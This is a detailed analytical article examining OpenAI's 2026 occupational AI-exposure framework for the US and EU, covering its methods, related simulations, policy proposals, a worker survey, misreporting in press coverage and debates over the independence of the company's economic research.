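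In the extreme scenario, workers' share of national income falls from 60% to 45%, but the economy is 32% larger. Because 45% of the larger economy equals about 59% of the original one, workers as a group earn roughly what they would have earned without AI, as Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) also reports. Cognitive workers earn less, however, while other workers earn more. Wages change most for workers like electricians, whom the framework places in the category with less immediate change.

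Korinek and colleagues don't present the scenarios as predictions or attach probabilities to them. The three paths barely differ until after 2027, so the quiet unemployment figures of early 2026 fit all three. The model is also too coarse to test OpenAI's categories, because it puts lawyers and data-entry clerks in the same group, with the same wage. It probably understates the harm to people who change occupations, because in the model they immediately earn the going wage in their new field and lose nothing for the skills they leave behind.

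### When AI fills the new jobs

*Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) simulates a much smaller labor market, in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside people. It has 300 people and 25 firms that each start with eight positions, and wages never change. People take time to find openings, while AI applicants see all of them at once and apply to five firms each period. Firms hire the cheapest adequate applicant, and they replace an employee with AI if the saving over 12 periods exceeds the cost of dismissal.

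The table shows the results when AI costs 70% of a person's wage.

| Size of the demand elasticity | Rise in unemployment, in percentage points | Fewer people employed, out of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7.2 | 21.6 |
| 2.0 | 4.1 | 12.2 |
| 4.0 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| 8.0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

By the textbook formula, an elasticity above 1 adds jobs if customers receive the whole saving. In the simulation, people lose jobs even at 2.0. Firms expand from 250 positions to 312, but AI takes many of them. OpenAI's flowchart doesn't allow for this possibility. The two sets of elasticities aren't comparable, however, because Fofanah's apply to single firms. A firm's customers can switch to a competitor, so its elasticity would normally be higher than that of a whole occupation.

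In the simulation, unemployment rises most, by 9.2 percentage points, when AI costs as much as a person. Firms then lay no one off, but they expand less and still fill many openings with AI. This result deserves some skepticism because a real firm that saves nothing by using AI has little reason to redesign its work around it, and because the simulation gives firms an effectively unlimited supply of AI applicants.

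Fofanah describes the parameters as stylized, so the numbers illustrate a mechanism and don't estimate its size in a real economy. The assumption of fixed wages matters in particular, because it means people in the simulation can't keep their jobs by accepting lower pay. In Korinek and colleagues' model, wages adjust slowly, and the slower they fall in cognitive occupations, the more of the damage comes as lost jobs rather than lower pay.

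Neither model accounts for people spending less when they lose work. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that theirs can't produce a downturn in which layoffs reduce demand and lead to more layoffs. If laid-off bookkeepers stop eating out, restaurants may need fewer cooks, even if AI can do little of a cook's work.

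## The European version

The US shares don't automatically apply elsewhere, because the share of jobs in each category depends on a country's mix of jobs, its laws and its public services. On 29 June 2026, OpenAI published a version for the European Union, timed to Chatterji's visit to Brussels. Richmond applied the method to 2,609 occupations from ESCO, the EU's official list of skills, qualifications and occupations.

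| | Higher automation potential | Will reorganize | May grow with AI | Less immediate change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | 18% | 24% | 12% | 46% |
| EU | 14% | 27% | 12% | 47% |
| Germany | 17% | 27% | 12% | 44% |
| Italy | 16% | 24% | 10% | 51% |
| Luxembourg | 13% | 41% | 22% | 25% |
| Romania | 10% | 20% | 11% | 59% |
| Sweden | 10% | 33% | 16% | 41% |

As in the US, these figures are shares of employment, not forecasts. OpenAI's *Mapping Europe’s AI Workforce Opportunity* (2026) calls the categories "a planning map".

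### How the countries differ

The share of jobs with higher automation potential ranges from 8.7% to 16.9% across the 27 member states. It is lowest in Latvia and Lithuania and highest in Germany and Greece. The other shares vary more, from 9.7% to 21.9% for jobs that may grow, 20.3% to 40.7% for jobs that will reorganize, and 24.9% to 58.8% for jobs with less immediate change. Luxembourg, a small country with a large financial sector, has the highest shares for growth and reorganization and the lowest for less immediate change. Without it, those three figures would be 16%, 33% and 40%, the last in the Netherlands.

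In both Romania and Sweden, 10% of jobs are in the category with higher automation potential. Romania has a smaller share of jobs that are highly exposed to AI (41%, compared with 59% in Sweden), but about a quarter of them are in this category. In Sweden, only about one in six are, because OpenAI expects either growing demand or a continued need for people in most of the highly exposed jobs. In Germany, three in ten highly exposed jobs have higher automation potential.

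An occupation gets the same category everywhere in the EU, so the country figures differ only because countries employ different numbers of people in each broad group of occupations. Two countries with the same employment in each group would get identical shares, even if only one required a license for a job. Richmond didn't measure impacts, though Schaefer (2026) wrote in *Can Europe's social model survive AI?* that OpenAI had found impacts that "varied widely from country to country."

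This fits poorly with the European report's central message, that institutions largely determine how AI's capabilities affect work, wages and employment. The labels partly reflect European institutions in general, but not the differences between countries' rules, such as Germany's and Romania's.

### From US task ratings to European jobs

Richmond treats exposure as the part of the framework that transfers most easily between countries, and takes the exposure scores from the US data. An official table links the 2,609 European occupations in ESCO to 940 American ones in O\*NET. Each of its 4,210 links is weighted according to how closely the two occupations match.

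| Type of match | Links | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 498 | 1.00 |
| Narrow | 227 | 0.90 |
| Close | 1,432 | 0.80 |
| Broad | 2,053 | 0.70 |

Suppose a European occupation has an exact link to a US occupation with 58% exposure and a broad link to one with 40%. If the score is a weighted average, the European occupation's exposure is (1.0 × 58 + 0.7 × 40) ÷ 1.7, or 50.6%. A simple average would give 49%, below the 50% cutoff.

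At least half of the European occupations link to only one US occupation, so a weighted average gives them that occupation's score unchanged, however loose the match. The European list is nearly three times as long as the American one, but the exposure scores are no more detailed. For example, ESCO has a separate entry for secondary school literature teachers, while O\*NET puts them in the same occupation as physics teachers.

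OpenAI re-estimated human necessity from the European job descriptions. Of the 2,609 job titles, 49% need a person for physical reasons, 28% for regulatory reasons or accountability, and 9% for relational reasons. Customs officers are in the regulatory group because someone has to answer for the use of public authority. The remaining 14% have no strong need for a person. This figure differs from the 14% of jobs with higher automation potential because it counts titles instead of workers and includes occupations that may grow, such as travel agents.

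OpenAI also made new estimates of demand elasticity with European buyers in mind. The median is about 0.7 in absolute value, and Richmond notes that the added demand at that level wouldn't fully make up for the labor saved. Demand is more elastic for travel agents and renewable-energy consultants, and less elastic for work tied to a fixed number of cases, such as births or shipments.

The last input is 2025 employment data from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, which covers only broad groups in the International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO). Richmond used 2024 US employment to estimate which jobs people in each group have. Richmond divided the US workers in each O\*NET occupation among the linked European occupations, then calculated what share of each broad group belongs in each category.

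Suppose this calculation puts 40% of a group of office jobs in the category with higher automation potential, and Germany has 2 million workers in that group. Then 800,000 of them count toward Germany's 17%. German offices may employ fewer data-entry clerks and more payroll specialists than American ones, but the calculation uses the American mix.

### The rules for sorting occupations

The European report states the rules more precisely than the US report does.

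| Exposure | Net employment effect | Strong need for a person | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | Doesn't matter | Doesn't matter | Less immediate change |
| 50% or more | Above zero | Doesn't matter | May grow with AI |
| 50% or more | Zero or below | Yes | Will reorganize |
| 50% or more | From −0.5% to just below zero | No | Will reorganize |
| 50% or more | Exactly zero, or below −0.5% | No | Higher automation potential |

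The treatment of small declines is hard to justify. Occupations in this band go into a category mostly for work that needs people, although OpenAI did not label them as needing people. The report's appendix leaves out the band and sorts all occupations without a positive net effect by human necessity alone.

Taken literally, the rules also put an occupation with no expected decline in a worse category than one expected to shrink by 0.3%. This is probably an oversight, but it could matter if the model often gave estimates of exactly zero. Customer service representatives may be an example. Richmond rates demand for their work as "unit elastic", which should put them near break-even, but still lists them as facing greater automation pressure. An estimated decline larger than 0.5% would also explain that listing.

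Because of the band, the assumed productivity gain matters more than in the US flowchart, which uses only the sign of the net effect. If a 10% gain reduced employment in an occupation by 0.6%, a 5% gain would reduce it by about 0.3%. Assuming the smaller gain would then move an occupation without a strong need for a person from higher automation potential to reorganization, even if its work and customers stayed the same.

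The net effect comes from a separate step, not directly from the elasticity. In that step, a model estimated both the labor saved and the labor added by extra output. The estimate of added labor allows for faster delivery, better quality and new uses, which the elasticity question leaves out. An occupation could therefore be in the growth category even if its customers respond only weakly to price.

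Richmond acknowledges that OpenAI had no separate data on how much of a productivity gain reaches customers as lower prices, and calls the estimates "structured model-based priors". This estimator's version name includes "us-production", which suggests that OpenAI used a similar model for the US. If so, the textbook formula only approximates the US results too.

The report describes the European benchmark as reproducible, but it doesn't include the exact prompts or the model version. According to its appendix, both are needed to reproduce the estimates.

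### Does Europe's mix of jobs explain the lower share?

Richmond writes that Europe's smaller share of jobs with higher automation potential reflects its mix of occupations. Relatively more Europeans work in manufacturing, skilled trades, transport, care, education and public services, while the US has relatively more jobs in management, sales and business services that people can deliver online.

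If the difference were mainly about physical work, a smaller share of jobs should be highly exposed to AI in Europe than in the US. By OpenAI's measure, the shares are almost the same, at 53% in the EU and 54% in the US. But Pietro Valetto, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, told Schaefer that Europe is "less exposed overall than the U.S." Schaefer also cites a 2023 European Central Bank report that rated only about 25% of European jobs as highly exposed.

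Because Richmond chose the 50% cutoff to preserve the US division, the one-point difference in exposure should mostly reflect differences in employment. The report also cites Europe's shorter working weeks as a reason not to convert the US version's 15-hour reference into the same percentage. Shorter weeks alone can't explain the choice of 50%, because 15 hours is only 43% of a 35-hour week.

Most of the gap between 14% and 18% must therefore arise among the highly exposed jobs, where human necessity and demand determine the category. Europe's mix of jobs could still account for some of it. For example, a larger share of teachers would put more employment in the reorganization category, because their work needs a person. But OpenAI also changed this part of the method most, with new necessity labels, elasticities and productivity effects.

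The band for small declines could explain much of the gap. Richmond counts occupations with an "ambiguous" demand offset as high-risk in the US report, but the European version puts them in the reorganizing category if the estimated decline is small. This would lower the share with higher automation potential and raise the reorganizing share, which matches the results. If such occupations without a strong need for a person made up 4% of European employment, counting them as the US report does would give 18% with higher automation potential and 23% reorganizing, almost the same as in the US.

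Richmond doesn't report how many jobs fall in the band, so the band's actual effect could be much smaller. OpenAI may also have used the same band in the US without mentioning it, in which case it would explain none of the gap.

Eurostat's employment count includes self-employed people and farmers, while the US job count leaves out the self-employed and most of agriculture. Farm work has little exposure to AI, so including it probably raises Europe's share of jobs with less immediate change and lowers the other three shares slightly.

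OpenAI could explain much of the gap between the US high-risk share of 18% and the European share of 14% by applying the US categories to European employment. If the result were about 14%, the mix of jobs would be a good explanation. If it were near 18%, the changes in method would explain the gap. OpenAI mentions a comparison between the US categories and the new ones in the European report but doesn't give the result. Until it does, the two shares aren't strictly comparable, and the difference between them is weak evidence that Europeans face less pressure from automation.

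### The Finnish check and the missing data

Richmond tested the assumed American job mix in one country, Finland. Statistics Finland publishes employment for much narrower groups of occupations than those in the Eurostat figures. Replacing the assumed mix with the actual Finnish mix from 2023 changed no category's share by more than 0.85 percentage points.

The error was much smaller than the four-point gap between Europe and the US, which suggests that borrowing the US mix has little effect on the broad results. But it is large enough to affect comparisons between similar countries. Czechia and Hungary, for example, differ by only about one percentage point on higher automation potential. The check also covers only Finland, and it doesn't test the exposure scores, necessity labels or estimated employment effects, which are the same for every member state.

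Another gap is that 136 of the 2,609 occupations, about 5%, have no exposure score because none of their US counterparts has one. Richmond leaves them without a category. Their workers still seem to count in the headline shares, because the method keeps Eurostat's total for each broad group and divides it using the other occupations. In effect, it assumes that the missing occupations resemble the rest of their group.

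The European version also lacks a comparison with actual AI use, and the US patterns might not apply because Europeans are less likely to use AI at work. In early 2026, 43% of US workers used generative AI for work, compared with 35.6% in Sweden and the Netherlands, 28.1% in France and 25.6% in Italy, according to Centre for Economic Policy Research figures reported by Schaefer. Slow adoption could delay the effects of AI in Italy, where the framework puts a relatively large share of jobs in the category with higher automation potential.

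The country-level usage data OpenAI released in October 2026 could partly fill this gap. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) also ranks countries by messages per person. But researchers would need to know how long European workers spend on each task, and Richmond notes that such data are less complete in Europe than in the US.

The European report doesn't compare the categories with unemployment either. It cites an ECB analysis of a 2025 survey, in which firms that used AI were not reducing employment relative to other firms, and intensive users were more likely to hire. This is some evidence against predictions of immediate layoffs, but growing firms may be more likely both to hire and to invest in AI. The survey result also doesn't show which occupations gained or lost workers.

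### Versions for other countries

As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published a version of the framework for any country outside the US and the EU. Richmond has presented it to the World Bank's office for Europe and Central Asia, but the bank's summary of the talk (World Bank, 2026) mentions no estimates for other countries.

The European method could produce rough estimates for other countries with little new data. It needs only a country's employment in each broad ISCO group and the share of each group that falls into each of the four categories. Many statistics offices publish the employment figures, so outside researchers could produce estimates for countries such as Norway or Turkey if OpenAI released the shares. These estimates would still rely on US task ratings, the US mix of jobs within each group, and labels designed for the EU, so they would be harder to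 defend the more a country's economy differed from those of the US and the EU.

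## What OpenAI proposed and what workers said

Both versions of the framework include policy ideas. In the US report, Richmond recommends a different response for each category and suggests reading these recommendations alongside a broader policy paper OpenAI published on 6 April 2026.

### A policy for each category

| Category | Main proposals | How they follow from the category |
|---|---|---|
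| Jobs at high automation risk | Early-warning systems, local monitoring, retraining and other help with changing jobs | Neither demand nor a need for people is likely to preserve the jobs |
| Jobs that will reorganize | Staffing standards, professional guidance, rules on human oversight | The work needs people, but perhaps fewer of them |
| Jobs that grow with AI | Training more workers, changing public purchasing and reimbursement | Jobs grow only if lower costs reach buyers and employers can find staff |
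| Jobs with less immediate change | Better measurement and continued monitoring | AI can do little of the work so far |

OpenAI proposes helping workers in jobs at high automation risk move to other work, ideally work where people remain essential. In its web article, it singles out places where these jobs are concentrated and workers with few related jobs to move into. For example, a county that depends on one large call center could plan retraining before the center cuts staff.

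The human necessity measure shows that a school needs teachers but not how many. Staffing standards can set a minimum. If classes are limited to 25 students, a school with 600 students in lessons at once needs at least 24 teachers, however much time AI saves them. Brookings' *A people-first vision for the future of work* goes further, arguing that licensing and minimum staffing could expand the workforce in teaching and care and improve those jobs.

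OpenAI also asks whether reorganized occupations will keep entry-level jobs where people can learn. A standard that sets only total staffing wouldn't guarantee those jobs, because an employer could meet it with experienced workers alone.

The way buyers pay often holds back jobs that could grow. If an insurer covers one therapy session a week, a therapist who saves time on notes can't easily use that time to give the same patient more care. Richmond recommends redesigning reimbursement but doesn't say how. An insurer could, for example, pay for short check-ins between sessions. Those payments would create some of the demand that the framework is supposed to predict, so they could change an occupation's category.

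### When an occupation is in the wrong category

The most expensive mistake may be to expect growth in an occupation that then shrinks. For example, a state might pay for more graphic design degrees because OpenAI rates demand for designers' work as highly elastic. That estimate covers only two to three years, and students who start a four-year degree in 2026 will graduate in 2030. If clients have learned to make their own designs with AI by then, the state will have trained people for jobs that no longer exist.

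If a government labels an occupation high-risk and students avoid it, employers may face a shortage of qualified people before AI can do the work.

Staffing standards could do harm if a government wrongly treated software development, or another occupation with elastic demand, as likely to reorganize. Requiring a minimum number of developers per project would keep software expensive and could prevent the growth that the elasticity estimate implies.

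For workers in the category with less immediate change, OpenAI proposed better statistics but no specific help. But a roofer who loses a job needs an income whether or not AI caused the loss.

One way to limit these errors is to help everyone who loses a job. Searchlight's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* describes a proposal by Will Raderman and Alex Mechanick to expand unemployment and re-employment programs for all workers, including those who can't prove that AI eliminated their jobs. Searchlight criticizes OpenAI for suggesting temporary aid for "industry-specific displacement" and compares the idea to Trade Adjustment Assistance, a defunct federal program for workers who lost jobs to foreign trade. That program's restrictive rules kept many people from getting help.

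Even when the framework puts an occupation in the right category, it doesn't show which workers need help most. *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) looked at savings, age, skills and local job opportunities. It found that 26.5 million of the 37.1 million workers highly exposed to AI were in occupations whose workers generally had a high capacity to change jobs. Another 6.1 million, mostly in clerical and administrative work, had little capacity to adapt, and 86% of them were women. The two approaches give partly similar results for clerical jobs, but the framework includes no information about workers themselves, which a government with a limited retraining budget would need.

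### The policy paper's ideas on work and income

The April policy paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, contains 20 ideas, about half of which concern work and income. According to OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, they include giving workers a formal say in how employers use AI, helping them start businesses, and making health care, retirement and training benefits portable between jobs. Portable benefits would help anyone who changes occupation, however the framework classifies that occupation.

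The proposal closest to the framework is a safety net that expands automatically. Cash payments, training support and wage insurance would increase when measures of AI-related displacement passed set limits, and shrink as the labor market recovered (Cabili, 2026, *OpenAI calls for robot taxes and a public wealth fund*). Wage insurance pays part of the difference when someone who has lost a job accepts a lower-paid one. If a bookkeeper went from $50,000 a year to $38,000, insurance covering half the loss would pay $6,000 a year.

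It is difficult to choose what should trigger expanded benefits. Research Live's *OpenAI encourages employers to convert AI efficiency gains into employee benefits* reports that OpenAI suggests tracking unemployment rates and signs of displacement in particular regions or industries. A hypothetical rule could expand benefits whenever a category's unemployment rate rose by at least 0.5 percentage points in two years. By early 2026, this rule would have expanded benefits for the jobs with less immediate change, where unemployment rose by 0.6 points, but not for the jobs at high automation risk, where it rose by 0.3. It would also have missed young people whom employers never hired.

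OpenAI also wants workers to share in productivity gains through better benefits, higher pay or shorter hours. It proposes trials of a 32-hour week with the same pay and output, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Proposes Four-Day Workweek To Harness AI Productivity Gains*. Workers who now work 40 hours would have to do the same work in 20% less time. In the occupations that will reorganize, where average exposure is 67%, they would have to become about 42% more productive on the exposed tasks. The 10% gain that Richmond uses in the framework would save them only about two and a half hours a week.

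A shorter week on the same pay could suit occupations with inelastic demand, because the employer uses the time AI saves to shorten hours instead of laying people off. It makes less sense for jobs that could grow, because that growth depends on lower prices. The employer's wage bill for the same output wouldn't fall, so it would have no savings to pass on to customers.

OpenAI suggests relying more on taxes on capital to pay for public programs as income from wages shrinks. The options include higher taxes on top capital gains and corporate income, and possibly "taxes related to automated labor" (Angelo 2026, *Sam Altman's big pitch to fix the big AI mess*). By the textbook formula, a tax that made AI more expensive and halved the labor AI saves would roughly halve both the job losses in shrinking occupations and the job gains in growing ones.

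A public wealth fund would give every citizen a stake in AI companies and the firms that use AI, and could pay out the returns. OpenAI leaves open where the money would come from. Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has separately proposed an annual tax of 2.5% of large companies' market value, payable in shares. Searchlight puts OpenAI's valuation at $852 billion, so the company would hand over about $21 billion in shares a year, or roughly $60 per US resident. The fund would therefore need shares from many companies over many years before its returns could replace much of anyone's wages.

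The paper's idea of expanding jobs in care, education and community services fits Richmond's hope that displaced workers can move to roles where people remain essential. But OpenAI estimates that demand for teaching and much care work responds weakly to price. AI alone wouldn't create many openings there, so governments would have to fund the new jobs.

OpenAI describes all these ideas as "early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the web page that accompanies the paper. By 9 June, the company had received more than 400 responses and was choosing researchers to receive grants of up to $100,000. Angelo saw little interest in regulating AI in the White House or Congress, although President Trump's AI policy framework in March included a proposal on skills and retraining.

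### Europe, and whether governments use the framework

In the European report, Richmond proposes the same help for workers in the higher-automation and reorganizing categories. Both groups would get training they can combine with a job, career guidance, and income support where they need it. Putting an occupation in the wrong one of these two categories would therefore do less harm, because its workers would still qualify for the same support.

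Richmond also wants the EU to expand its planned AI Observatory to combine data on vacancies, wages, training and job changes. Member states would then write national readiness plans that include "flexicurity", a model associated with Denmark that pairs easy hiring and firing with generous benefits and retraining. Other ideas are to involve workers in designing policy, teach everyone basic AI skills, and run pilot programs to learn what raises earnings and job quality.

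The report lists questions for this research, including how much demand and employment change when AI lowers the price of an occupation's output. Results from good pilots could replace the language model's estimates of demand and so improve both the categories and the policies.

No government appears to have used the framework to design or target a policy by early December 2026. In June, OpenAI promised to develop its European ideas with governments and others over the following months.

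Governments can monitor AI's effects without OpenAI's categories. California's employment department helped create a tracker of unemployment insurance claims among workers exposed to AI. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* uses the tracker to show how hard it is to separate AI's effects from other influences on the economy, which will be a problem for any early-warning system.

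### What workers told OpenAI

In early May 2026, OpenAI published an issue of its policy newsletter, *AI at Work, Spring 2026*, with results from a survey of 5,060 people conducted through TrueDot. OpenAI sorted respondents into the four categories by occupation.

People in jobs at high automation risk were no more worried about losing work than most others, and were about as likely to expect their jobs to still need people in two to five years. People in jobs with less immediate change were the least worried. Those in jobs that could grow were the most worried, with 51% concerned that AI might reduce the need for people in their roles. They also used AI most, with 72% using it at least weekly and 42% several times a day. A quarter of them wanted workers to get a share of the gains if AI made their workplace more productive, compared with 16% of the general population.

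OpenAI also reports that high-risk workers were much more likely to want controls and a say over AI at work, and attributes this to their awareness of the risk. That explanation fits poorly with the workers' answers about job security. OpenAI's example also concerns access more than control, since these workers more often wanted the best AI tools to go to "people like me" instead of first to big companies. Clerical workers use AI less than their exposure would predict, so some may want tools that their employers haven't given them. Others may already have managers who monitor their work closely, and may not want AI to add to that monitoring.

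### Why the growth group worries most

OpenAI offers two explanations. People in this group know more about what AI can do because they use it so much, and one in three works in a technology-related field, where companies have announced many layoffs.

A larger survey supports the first explanation. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 25,000 US workers between December 2024 and March 2026 for *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*. On average, workers put their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20%. The figure was 25% for those who used AI at work and 18% for those who didn't. Even among similar workers in the same broad occupation group, those who used AI ten more hours a week put their chance of job loss 3.2 percentage points higher. The workers who feared AI most were more likely to use it for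 programming and mathematics, and less likely to use it for writing.

Hartley and colleagues think workers learn from experience how well AI could replace them. Fear for their jobs may also lead workers to practice more with AI to keep up. So far, the researchers have found no statistically significant effect of AI on job postings or layoffs in more exposed occupations.

They also found that fear was more common among workers in more exposed occupations (21%) than in less exposed ones (16%). This is consistent with OpenAI's survey, which found the least worry in the category with the lowest exposure. Among highly exposed jobs, however, workers' fears in OpenAI's survey didn't follow the framework's ranking of risk.

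The workers may be right where they disagree with the framework. A designer may know from talking to clients whether they would buy more design work at a lower price, while OpenAI relied on a language model's estimates. The large share of technology workers in the growth group also suggests that it includes software developers, but employment of young developers has already fallen.

The growth group's heavy AI use is further evidence that many people who use ChatGPT for clerical tasks are not clerks. This is relevant to interpreting the ChatGPT data, in which realized exposure is slightly higher for high-risk jobs.

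OpenAI's newsletter doesn't give the survey's dates, weighting, full questions or the number of people in each category. If the groups matched their shares of US jobs, the growth group would have about 600 respondents and the high-risk group about 900. With groups of that size, a difference in worry of less than about 5 percentage points could be due to chance. The 9-point gap on sharing the gains is probably too large to be due to chance. But without the full question, it isn't clear whether the other 75% of the growth group opposed sharing the gains or chose another answer from a list.

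## Press coverage and OpenAI's independence

Few people will read a thirty-page report, so most who learn about the framework will do so through the news. The first US articles presented it mainly as reassuring. Axios put "less doom and gloom" in its headline, and MarketWatch called the AI job apocalypse overstated in the headline of Kollmeyer's article. Kollmeyer contrasted the report with a Citrini Research scenario that had shaken markets some months earlier, in which AI wipes out white-collar jobs and damages the whole economy.

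The headlines reflect only half of Chatterji's message. In the introductory note, he warns against overstating immediate disruption, but he also warns that "we cannot be complacent", because AI is improving fast enough to cause broader disruption later.

Kollmeyer's article also claims, in its opening, that 18% of US jobs are at higher risk of being eliminated. This is much more alarming than Richmond's wording, "relatively higher short-term automation risk".

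In France, the trade site Electron Libre covered the European version under the headline "AI Will Transform European Jobs More Than It Will Replace Them". It described Europe's transition as significantly different from America's, with more reorganization than pure automation. But by OpenAI's figures, jobs that will be reorganized outnumber those at high automation risk in both, by 27% to 14% in the EU and 24% to 18% in the US. The gap is wider in Europe, though changes in OpenAI's method may explain much of the difference.

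### Claims that don't match the report

| Article | Claim | What Richmond's figures support |
|---|---|---|
| Axios | Compared with people in less exposed jobs, those in the most vulnerable ones use AI for triple the number of relevant tasks | ChatGPT use covers 26% of exposed time in high-risk jobs and 23% in jobs with less immediate change. The users' occupations are unknown |
| Axios | These workers use AI for less than a quarter of what it could handle | Realized exposure is 23.8% of all task time, or just over a quarter of the exposed time |
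| MarketWatch | The jobs at highest risk show the least realized exposure | They show the most |
| MarketWatch | Workplaces in the riskiest fields could dwindle to a few employees | Richmond gives no such estimate |
| National Review | 12% of occupations could gain workers, and 46% of jobs face no near-term change | The 12% is a share of jobs, and the 46% face less change |

MarketWatch's claim about realized exposure reverses the finding. Kollmeyer may have confused realized exposure with the gap between theoretical and realized exposure, which is largest for the high-risk jobs. The mistake suggests that AI has hardly reached these jobs, but Richmond's data show more ChatGPT use for their tasks than for the tasks of any other category.

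The Axios claim about workers is easier to understand. Richmond states that OpenAI does not "observe or infer the occupations of any user", but only in a technical passage. In the key takeaways, Richmond writes that ChatGPT is used about three times more "among jobs" at risk, and later that those jobs have "the highest adoption". Most readers would take this to mean that data-entry clerks are using ChatGPT, but many of the users may have other jobs.

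All three US articles also omit that a language model estimated how demand responds to price, and that OpenAI used a model to decide which occupations need a person. Richmond discloses both. Readers need this information to judge the numbers, and without it they could reasonably assume that economists had measured these things.

Axios and MarketWatch also quote no economist from outside OpenAI on the report. Axios saw it before publication, when few outsiders could have read it, and MarketWatch's article appeared the next day. The only outside economist in this early coverage is Michael Strain, who works with OpenAI.

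### Strain's assessment

Strain, who holds a chair in political economy at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the report "insightful" in National Review and supports Richmond's approach with examples. AI might one day be able to do a federal judge's work, but the legal system is unlikely to let a language model sentence criminals. Cheaper software could create work for more engineers, but lower prices would do little to increase the number of chief executives, since each company needs only one.

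These are good reasons to look beyond exposure, and they fit how economists usually think about technology and jobs. But they don't show that the 18% is accurate, because a language model's estimate of demand could be wrong even if demand matters. Strain doesn't discuss how OpenAI produced the estimates.

Strain is also more optimistic about the long run than Richmond. Strain writes that about 60% of the jobs people held in 2018 had not been invented as of 1940, and that AI will likewise create work nobody can foresee. Strain predicts with high confidence that AI will raise workers' productivity, wages and incomes overall, while creating losers as well as winners. The framework can't support or contradict these predictions because it sorts a fixed list of existing occupations and doesn't estimate wages.

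The article discloses the relationship with OpenAI and praises the company's commitment to studying its users' data and sharing the results. It doesn't describe the work or state whether OpenAI pays for it. The relationship doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason not to treat the article as an independent review.

### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

OpenAI's economic researchers once belonged to a team that studied whether the world was ready for highly capable AI. Its head, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024 and said at the time that it had become hard to publish on every topic that mattered to him. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved the economic researchers under Chatterji, the new chief economist.

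In December 2025, WIRED reported that at least two people had left the economic research team amid concerns about what it could publish. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) summarizes the report. One of them, the economist Tom Cunningham, left in September 2025. In a farewell message to colleagues, Cunningham described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". Anonymous sources told WIRED that the company had become more cautious about work on harms such as job losses and preferred to promote good news, such as a finding that its AI saved users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

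OpenAI denied suppressing research. Its spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji, and that the team studied disruption as well as benefits. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, responded to Cunningham's concerns in an internal message, writing that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects, but that it also puts AI into the world and so is "expected to take agency for the outcomes."

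Kwon's answer does not rule out the problem Cunningham described. A company that takes responsibility for outcomes might publish a worrying result with a plan to deal with it, but it might also withhold the result until it has a plan, and outsiders would not know.

The dispute predates the framework. Cunningham left three months before Richmond joined, so the WIRED report is not evidence that anyone altered or withheld the framework's results. Cunningham now works at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Chatterji and colleagues still list a Thomas Cunningham as a co-author of OpenAI's public usage data, presumably for work done before the departure.

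The report contains results that a team doing only advocacy might have left out. Its unemployment table doesn't support the distinctions between the categories, and by its estimates 42% of jobs are in occupations that could need fewer workers. OpenAI had already written in a workforce policy document that some jobs would disappear and that "we should be clear-eyed about that" (OpenAI, 2025).

It is also unclear which result would suit OpenAI best. A low estimate of AI's effect on jobs may calm voters and lawmakers, while investors and corporate customers may see a high one as a sign that the product can do a lot of work. Companies that make pessimistic forecasts can draw suspicion too. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has often warned that AI could automate much white-collar work, and eWeek reports that David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to win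 favorable regulation.

OpenAI's communications staff take part in some of its research. In the acknowledgments of a later paper on Codex, Johnston and colleagues thank Friedlander for editorial feedback, name four reviewers, and disclose that two of the academic co-authors worked as paid contractors. Editorial feedback may mean only help with clear writing, and naming the people involved is good practice. Richmond's report has no acknowledgments, so readers can't tell who commented on it or whether anyone outside the company reviewed it.

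The line between research and advocacy is harder to see in the web article. OpenAI filed it under Global Affairs, while it released the October usage data under Research. The article also makes an unsupported "three times" comparison with the whole workforce. This looks more like carelessness than spin, since the error makes AI's reach into vulnerable jobs seem larger.

### Economists who join AI companies

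Independent experts who can judge this research are becoming harder to find. Tiku (2026) reports in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* that Google and Anthropic had hired three leading economics professors since May. Google hired Imas, who argues that whether AI eliminates jobs depends partly on how demand responds to price. Anthropic hired Anton Korinek and Chad Jones. All three are on leave from their universities, and Chatterji is on leave from Duke.

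Molly Kinder, a former Brookings researcher who now runs an organization on AI and workers, told Tiku that the new hires would probably push for more public data. But she said that few experts both understand the technology and have the public's trust, and that the public would lose if those experts could no longer speak freely. Brad Carson, who chairs a political group backed by Anthropic, said he had received policy papers by former academics whose new employers in the tech industry had forbidden them to publish. He wouldn't name the companies, so it is unclear whether OpenAI was one of them.

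Stephen Casper of Harvard's Kennedy School said that even the prospect of a job can influence research. He said most people on one floor at MIT had some idea of working at Anthropic in the future. If that is typical, working at a university does not guarantee a researcher's independence from AI companies.

Chatterji's defense, as Tiku reports it, is that publishing quickly helps policymakers and business leaders act while there is still time. This is an advantage over academic journals, which can take years to publish a paper. But it also means that a figure such as the 18% may reach lawmakers before anyone outside OpenAI has tested it.

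Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, discussed the hiring of economists, along with AI agents and AI apps, in a May 2026 interview, MIT Technology Review's *Three things in AI to watch, according to a Nobel-winning economist* (2026). Acemoglu has long doubted that AI will raise productivity as much as its makers expect, but he still told Guggenheim (2026) in July, in *AI’s Economic Reckoning*, that 10% job displacement within the next decade was likely. His figure is a forecast of jobs displaced over ten years, so it is not a lower estimate of what OpenAI's 18% measures.

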